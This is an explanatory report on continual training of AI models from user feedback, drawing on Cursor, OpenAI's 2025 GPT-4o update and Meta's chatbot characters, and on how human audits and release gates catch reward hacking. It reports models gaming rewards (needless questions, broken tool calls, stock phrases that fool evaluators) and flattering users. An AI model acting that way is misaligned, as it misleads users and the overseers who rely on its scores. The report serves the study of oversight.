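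The claim has some merit, since a programmer whose program won't start will complain or delete the code, and a flawed benchmark can't do either. But Cursor's examples support it only weakly. Real users were present in both episodes, and the reward still favoured the trick. When Composer sent broken tool calls, any annoyance this caused never reached the training data, because Cursor was discarding those examples. When it asked needless questions, users' impatience either wasn't measured or carried too little weight. Staff found this second problem by watching how often Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is true, but whether the reward captures what users want is still in doubt.

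Users can also penalize only the faults they notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that is discovered months later will already have counted as one the user kept. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This should help with faults that are visible when the task ends, but not with those that surface later.

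Frequent releases let Cursor replace a bad version within hours, but they also let small losses add up. Releasing a version every five hours produces about 34 a week. If the release tests compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of half a per cent each time, quality could fall by 16 per cent in a week without any version failing a test.

A more defensible version of Cursor's claim is that live use gives an operator more chances to catch a reward hack, provided that someone is tracking measures other than the reward. Two other companies' experience supports this, and in OpenAI's case users contributed to the problem.

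### The update that ChatGPT's users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This is the best-documented case of users' reactions entering the reward of a very widely used model, though it wasn't a continuous loop, because OpenAI trained the update as a batch and people decided whether to release it.

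OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

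Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two adjustments that each shift a fifth of the weight to ratings could therefore pass separate tests but fail when combined.

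Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this round of testing. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

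The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback the update was trained on. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update's new reward also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether its answers have become better or only more pleasing.

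OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. This partly supports Cursor's claim, since feedback from real users helped expose the fault within days. However, it did so only after the update had reached everyone, and the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had failed to capture that feedback.

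OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, giving human judgement more power over automatic measures after those measures had failed.

### Meta's characters and the limits of a thumbs-up

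*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public, roughly one a month. It aimed to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth (how regularly people chat) and depth (how much active users chat). In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight public versions raised engagement, the best by 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

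People do much of the scoring in this loop. For each version, Meta samples recent conversations, has trained annotators compare possible replies, and trains reward models on their choices. Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the chat within ten minutes. It chose not to use these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues say that how to use them effectively this way is an open research question.

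They gave three reasons. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries, so the signal rewarded flattery. The ratio of good to bad reactions also differed between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of chat and ignoring the quality of the reply. And users seldom rated a clarifying question, giving their thumbs-up instead to the concrete answer that came later, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking. Composer's reward had the opposite bias. Small decisions about how to turn a reaction into a number can evidently affect whether a loop produces too many questions or too few.

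Meta ended up using two of the predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the chat, only to help rank candidate replies when it picked training examples.

Relying on annotators didn't prevent over-optimisation. On public conversations, the reward model preferred the twelfth version to its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. When the version went live, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The model had also begun to use emojis throughout its replies. The pattern Gao and colleagues described, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the true score starts to fall, had appeared in a commercial product. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning. That threshold is based on a single bad version,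 though the next three versions stayed below it and engagement recovered.

Meta's data also show how quickly a learned checker goes out of date. The table gives the accuracy of two types of reward model at predicting which of two replies annotators preferred. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Comparisons collected by | Reward model last trained in September 2024 | Reward model trained up to that date |
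|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| November 2024 | 55.8% | 72.5% |
| December 2024 | 57.5% | 74.2% |

When annotators chatted with the characters live instead of reading logged conversations, the September reward model's accuracy was between 50 and 51 per cent on every later batch. Some of this low accuracy may reflect peculiarities of each batch. Even so, a loop that stopped collecting human comparisons and kept its last reward model would soon rely on judgements that were right only slightly more often than chance. Fresh human comparisons restored the accuracy each time.

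In a smaller experiment, a habit spread by another route. Meta removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so using emojis could not directly raise a reply's score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the logged conversations used as prompts, which contained emojis that the model imitated. In a continuous loop, the model's own earlier replies make up half of those conversations, so it can keep imitating a habit that is no longer rewarded.

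### What the companies' figures leave out

Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own products. They choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs or repeat the tests. The accounts are still useful, and the admissions of failure are probably the most credible parts, since they don't make the company look good. But a company can describe only the failures it noticed. Cursor found one of its model's hacks because a chart showed a sharp drop in editing. A hack that didn't show up on any chart would still be in the model, and Cursor's post wouldn't mention it.

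Meta's A/B tests usually last a week and compare a new version with the one already in use. They are good at catching a sudden fault like the twelfth version's, but can easily miss a slow drift across ten versions or harm to users that takes months to appear.

Most importantly, few of the figures measure whether the answers were right. Carlson and colleagues discovered the decline in NELL by having people check whether its facts were true. Cursor reports on edits that users kept and on their complaints, and Meta reports engagement. Nie and colleagues do give scores on tests with answer keys, but only for versions from before the public launch. The last of those scored 50.5 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 68.0 for the Llama model it was built on, and 66.6 per cent on a set of programming problems, compared with 86.0. Mathematical ability wasn't Meta's aim. The public versions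 may have done better or worse on these tests, and nine months of rising engagement doesn't show which.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud that learns from the code programmers end up with, rather than from a score based on their reactions. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves on, then treats whatever code is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. One language model trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion, another filters out bad examples, and the completion model trains on the rest. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

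A programmer's final code contains far more information than a thumbs-up, and the gain is the largest any of these companies reports for a coding product. But the final code is only what the programmer was content to leave at that moment, possibly before anyone had run it, so Tencent's team goes too far in calling it "irrefutable ground truth". If a programmer accepts a suggested line without noticing a subtle bug, the bug enters the training data as a correct answer, and the acceptance rate goes up.

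## How much human checking a loop still needs

People can't check every answer a loop logs, but they can check a few hundred a week. They can use those checks in training, to keep the reward partly tied to ground truth, or hold them back to measure how often the model is right.

### Known answers on one problem in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, varied how many known answers a training run received. In their method, a model solves a problem, and an evaluator reads the solution and answers a general question about it, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes". That comes to −0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent, −0.69 for 50 per cent and −4.6 for 1 per cent. With several questions or several evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum:

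reward = Σ weight × log(probability of the wanted answer)

In the main experiment, the model being trained also served as the evaluator, using its current weights. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on school mathematics problems soon rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost matching a run rewarded for correct answers. Some of that rise may only reflect better formatting.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward went on rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with stock phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repetitions of the final answer. Adding three frozen models from other companies as evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

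Giving the evaluator the correct answers to some problems before it judged the solutions prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10 per cent of the problems, and fell only slightly when they did so for 1 per cent.

Such a small share of problems with known answers can work because the policy can't distinguish them from the others, so it can't limit its tricks to the others. Using the logarithm of the "Yes" probability as the reward probably helps too. Suppose a stock phrase raises that probability from 95 to 99 per cent on ordinary problems, which adds 0.04 to the reward. On a problem with a known answer, the evaluator might give a wrong solution a "Yes" probability of one in 10,000, for a reward of −9.2. If 1 per cent of problems are like that, the trick loses 0.09 on average, more than twice what it gains.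 With the plain probability as the reward, the trick would lose at most 0.01, so it would still raise the average reward.

The result comes from one small model on school problems, most of which it solved. Knowing the answers also doesn't determine what the model should learn. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts showed a model the true answer during training and a random wrong answer in the test. A model rewarded for matching the true answer learned to justify whatever answer it saw. When the evaluator was instead asked whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the trained model scored over 80 per cent on the same test. A person had to recognise the difference between these two criteria and write the second one.

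### Choosing what to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that supplying far more true answers can bring no benefit. They trained Qwen3 models on the DAPO competition problems with a majority-vote reward, but used the true answer instead of the vote on 20 per cent of the problems. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests.

| Source of the reward | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
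|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with true answers on a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, with true answers on a chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers on every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

When a random fifth of the problems were labelled, the models did no better than with votes alone, and training still collapsed. Wrong votes on the other problems seem to have caused the collapse, because training became stable when Wang and colleagues removed them. Models trained on only the labelled fifth also did better than models trained on both labels and votes, so an automatic score that is often wrong can be worse than no score.

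At least two differences could explain why 1 per cent was enough in one experiment and 20 per cent wasn't in the other. Competition problems produce many more wrong votes than school problems. A stock phrase is the same on every problem, so a few known answers can penalise it everywhere, whereas a true answer to one problem doesn't directly correct a wrong vote on another. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

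CARE chose which questions to label by estimating how much a true answer would change the update. Suppose a model answers the question about working days in March eight times, five times with 19 and three times with 20. The vote rewards 19. If the right answer is 20, a label reverses every reward, so it is very useful. If none of the eight answers is right, the label only cancels the update, which counts for half as much on the measure Wang and colleagues use. If all eight answers are 19, the label changes nothing, because equal rewards produce no update. Even labeling that unanimous mistake every day wouldn't correct it unless the loop also trained directly on the right answer.

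CARE estimates these values before anyone supplies a label, using small classifiers based on the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the spread of its votes. CARE trains on the votes most likely to be right, sends the most valuable doubtful problems for labelling and drops the rest. This closed between 55 and 88 per cent of the gap between voting and full labels. On the smallest model, labelling 40 per cent of the problems matched labelling all of them.

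The first labels improve a model far more than later ones. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different numbers of labelled problems. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 19.0 per cent to 39.4 with 1,000 labels, 43.1 with 4,000 and 45.5 with 45,000. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to the first 1,000, with votes or confidence as the reward, left the score between 39.2 and 40.0.

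TraPO got more from the same unlabelled problems by training only on selected ones. It tracks how the model's success rate on each labelled problem changes during training, and how often the model's answers to each unlabelled problem agree with its own vote. It then trains on the unlabelled problems whose curves look most like the labelled ones. This raised the score to 42.6 per cent. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it reached 45.6 per cent, level with the model trained on 45,000 labels. In the paper's results, TraPO is slightly behind on two benchmarks and tied on a third, although the abstract claims a win on every one. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, also report in *GeoMin* that they beat full supervision with 10 per cent of the labels.

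*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) predicts that a model's own labels can replace verification when its errors are rare and unrelated, because each update adds up the effects of many problems and mistakes peculiar to single problems tend to cancel out. It also predicts that these labels will fail when many problems share an error, as with a common misconception. An operator who followed this reasoning would spend human time on the subjects where the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

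### A few good labels over a longer run

Those experiments all used fixed sets of problems. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested something closer to a continuous loop. Small Qwen3 models worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In most of the 127 runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped in a simulated online store.

When the loop judged the model's attempts against the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. One such run continued for a simulated year and stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. In five other year-long runs, the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction. Those runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

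Kongsilp also tried a separate, frozen judge that accepted an attempt only if the user clearly approved of the result. It accepted about two attempts a day, and in the four runs that survived the first night, at most 10 per cent of those were failures. These runs stayed near the true-outcome runs for two weeks, then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but the decline suggests that the same daily supply of good labels may sustain a loop for weeks but not for months.

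A few bad labels did much more harm. Of the 20 runs that used a version of the separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. In one batch of collapsed runs, the failed attempts all ended with the shopper warmly thanking the model for trying and then leaving.

The gains and collapses both look dramatic in this setting because almost all the model learned was to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. The products it bought didn't match the requests any better than before. The models that judged themselves also got second attempts and an extra kind of training, which the models trained on true outcomes did not get, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

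### Measuring accuracy from a few hundred answers

Labels held back from training can tell an operator how often the model is right. The loop already has a judge's verdict on every answer, and a human audit sample adds people's verdicts on a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine the two that makes no assumptions about how good the judge is. In its simplest form, which *PERRY* (2025) sets out,

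estimated accuracy = judge's average over all answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 94 per cent of a million logged answers. People check a random 400 and mark 352 (88 per cent) right. The judge passed 32 answers that people marked wrong and failed 8 that they marked right. Its pass rate on the sample is therefore too high by (32 − 8) ÷ 400, or 6 points, so the corrected estimate of the share of all logged answers that are right is 94 − 6 = 88 per cent.

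The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to the next, is about 1.55 points. With the 400 human verdicts alone, it would be 1.62. The judge's million verdicts therefore reduce the error about as much as 38 more human verdicts would.

The judge agreed with people on 90 per cent of the sample, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 88 per cent. The judge adds so little because its benefit depends on how well its verdicts track the human ones, and the squared correlation between them is only 0.18. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a value of at least 0.4, at which a judge makes a human sample as informative as one about one and a half times its size.

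A poor judge can make the estimate worse, because the formula brings in the judge's random errors as well as its information. In simulations with a small judge model, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) found that the judge's raw scores raised the effective sample size by 2 per cent on one task and cut it by 40 per cent on a coding task. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight chosen from the data. The weight falls towards zero if the judge is useless. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58, and it lowers the standard error to 1.47 points.

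Without the correction, the judge's average can be badly misleading. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt included a few worked examples of accepting and rejecting answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one set of video questions rose by 26.8 points, though the answers hadn't changed. An operator who edits a judge's prompt between releases could mistake such a jump for an improvement in the model.

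### How large the sample has to be

The precision of an audit depends on how many answers people check, and hardly at all on how many the loop logs. Checking 400 random answers gives a margin of about three percentage points either way, whether they come from ten thousand logged answers or a billion. A margin of one point would take about 4,000 checked answers.

Detecting a change in accuracy takes more checks than estimating accuracy for a single release. If accuracy falls from 88 to 85 per cent between two releases, comparing a sample of 400 answers from each will show a statistically significant drop only about a quarter of the time. Detecting the drop four times out of five takes about 2,000 checks per release, which no team could sustain at Cursor's pace of several releases a day. Rare faults are even harder to detect. If one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous error, a sample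 of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none.

Repeated checking raises the chance of a wrong estimate. An ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so an operator who computes a fresh one every week has a 93 per cent chance of at least one miss in a year. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. These intervals still apply to a fixed set of answers, so the operator can't simply reuse checks on last month's model for this month's.

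The same work tested whether choosing which answers people audit reduces the number of human labels needed. A learned selection rule needed 10.4 per cent fewer labels than random selection. Choosing the answers with the lowest judge confidence saved almost no labels, and choosing those on which judges disagreed was markedly worse than random. CARE's gains from selection were much larger, but it was selecting labels for training, whereas an auditor also has to find errors on which every judge's confidence is high.

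*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an audit of a judge that decides which machine-written recommendations a live product shows its users. Every week, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, and their majority view counted as the truth. The sample deliberately overrepresented new titles, where the judge was most likely to drift, so its average would need reweighting to estimate results for all traffic. Throughout a large online test, the judge agreed with the majority about as well as individual raters did.

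The raters also repeatedly found kinds of failure that did not show up in the agreement scores, and the team's experts rewrote the guidelines when a pattern recurred. A judge and its raters can agree perfectly under a guideline that omits something important, so part of an audit's value comes from people reading the answers.

Human raters also make mistakes, and if a wrong answer convinces both them and the judge, the formula counts it as correct. Using three raters helps if their mistakes are independent, but none of them can check a count of working days without counting the days.

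### What the safeguards catch

An audit can reveal a gap between reward and accuracy only if its data wasn't used in training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data both trains the predictor and corrects it, the predictor's errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. A loop that trains its judge on last week's audit and then reuses that audit would make this mistake. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), separate data exposed the gap, as accuracy on 200 held-out problems stayed flat or fell while the judge used in training accepted more and more answers. In the self-rewarded training runs on DAPO, a small held-out sample also showed when to stop.

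An independent checker, such as a frozen judge, can't drift with the policy, but it can still be wrong. Kongsilp's frozen judge was given only the user's request and reaction. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, it classified their thanks accurately, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures. Adding more models doesn't solve this either, as the collapse under four evaluators showed.

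The evidence for calibrated judges is more encouraging. A judge is calibrated if, among the answers it rates 80 per cent likely to be right, about 80 per cent are. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B against such a judge, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, even as the policy's answers changed. The average gap between the judge's probabilities and the truth was 0.074, against 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. Longer answers earned no extra reward. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in reward hacking, but it comes from one small policy and doesn't rule out a later collapse. The better reward only partly produced a better policy. On problems with a single right answer among eight, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3 per cent of the time, against 52.3 per cent for the ordinary judge.

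**Drift limits.** A KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from the answers on which the checker was last tested. *C-GRPO* (2026) derives a limit on how out of date the checker's thresholds can become between recalibrations. The limit grows with the square root of the number of training steps between them, so recalibrating a quarter as often takes a quarter of the work and doubles the possible error. The limit is proved under smoothness assumptions rather than measured, and it covers only drift in the policy. Users also change, which may partly explain why Meta's reward model went out of date within a month.

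**Release gates.** A gate catches only the losses it tests for. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 30 days on conversations that a database check had confirmed as successful, so every label was right. Its success rate rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 per cent on telecom tasks, which it never practised. A gate that tested only airline tasks would have let the update through. About three quarters of the successful conversations came from airline tasks, and Kongsilp suggests that learning from success may narrow a model towards what it already does well. The tests were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise, so the airline gain is uncertain. Someone also has to decide in advance which results are bad enough to stop a release, as Cursor's automatic release tests and OpenAI's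 overruled testers show.

Rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, limits how long a bad update lasts once somebody notices it. Kongsilp's runs suggest that waiting for a loop to recover by itself is a poor alternative. One collapsed run scored zero for 60 days while it kept retraining on its early mistakes. Kongsilp didn't test a rollback, but restoring the weights alone probably wouldn't have fixed that run, because the next night's training would have reused any bad examples still in the buffer.

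### Consent and missing conversations

The law limits which logged queries a company can train on. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. If it relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, people can object. OpenAI and Anthropic offer consumers a setting that keeps their chats out of training, and AI companies commonly exclude business customers' data by default.

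People who discuss medical records or company secrets have more reason to opt out of sharing their conversations, so the loop learns least from the kinds of questions they ask. Human reviewers will miss the same questions if they may read only the conversations of people who agreed. Suppose 70 per cent of users agree and get right answers 90 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent get them 80 per cent of the time. True accuracy is 87 per cent, but an audit of consenting users will give about 90 per cent, however many answers people check. An operator could pay people to write and check similar questions, but only if it knows roughly what the missing conversations are about.

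A company can also delete a conversation from its logs and its buffer, but training on it has already changed the model's weights, and nobody has a reliable way to reverse that one conversation's influence without a lot of computation. When a loop updates every few hours, people have very little time to withdraw a conversation before the model trains on it.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

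The EU's AI Act has explicit rules on continual learning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Most general chat assistants and code editors fall outside these rules unless someone uses them for a high-risk purpose.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware that they may trust it too readily. The article doesn't require a person to approve every answer or update. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. An operator that trains a model on its predecessor's answers would have to show how it controls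 that risk.

Article 43(4) is the provision most directly relevant to frequent updates. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, whenever its provider substantially modifies it. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. A provider can plausibly describe a plan to retrain a credit model monthly within stated error limits, but would struggle to describe in advance what a model will learn from whatever its users reward.

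These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer applying to market a device submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The method has to cover the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the way updates reach users, so people write the release gate,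 and a regulator reviews it, before any retraining under the plan begins.
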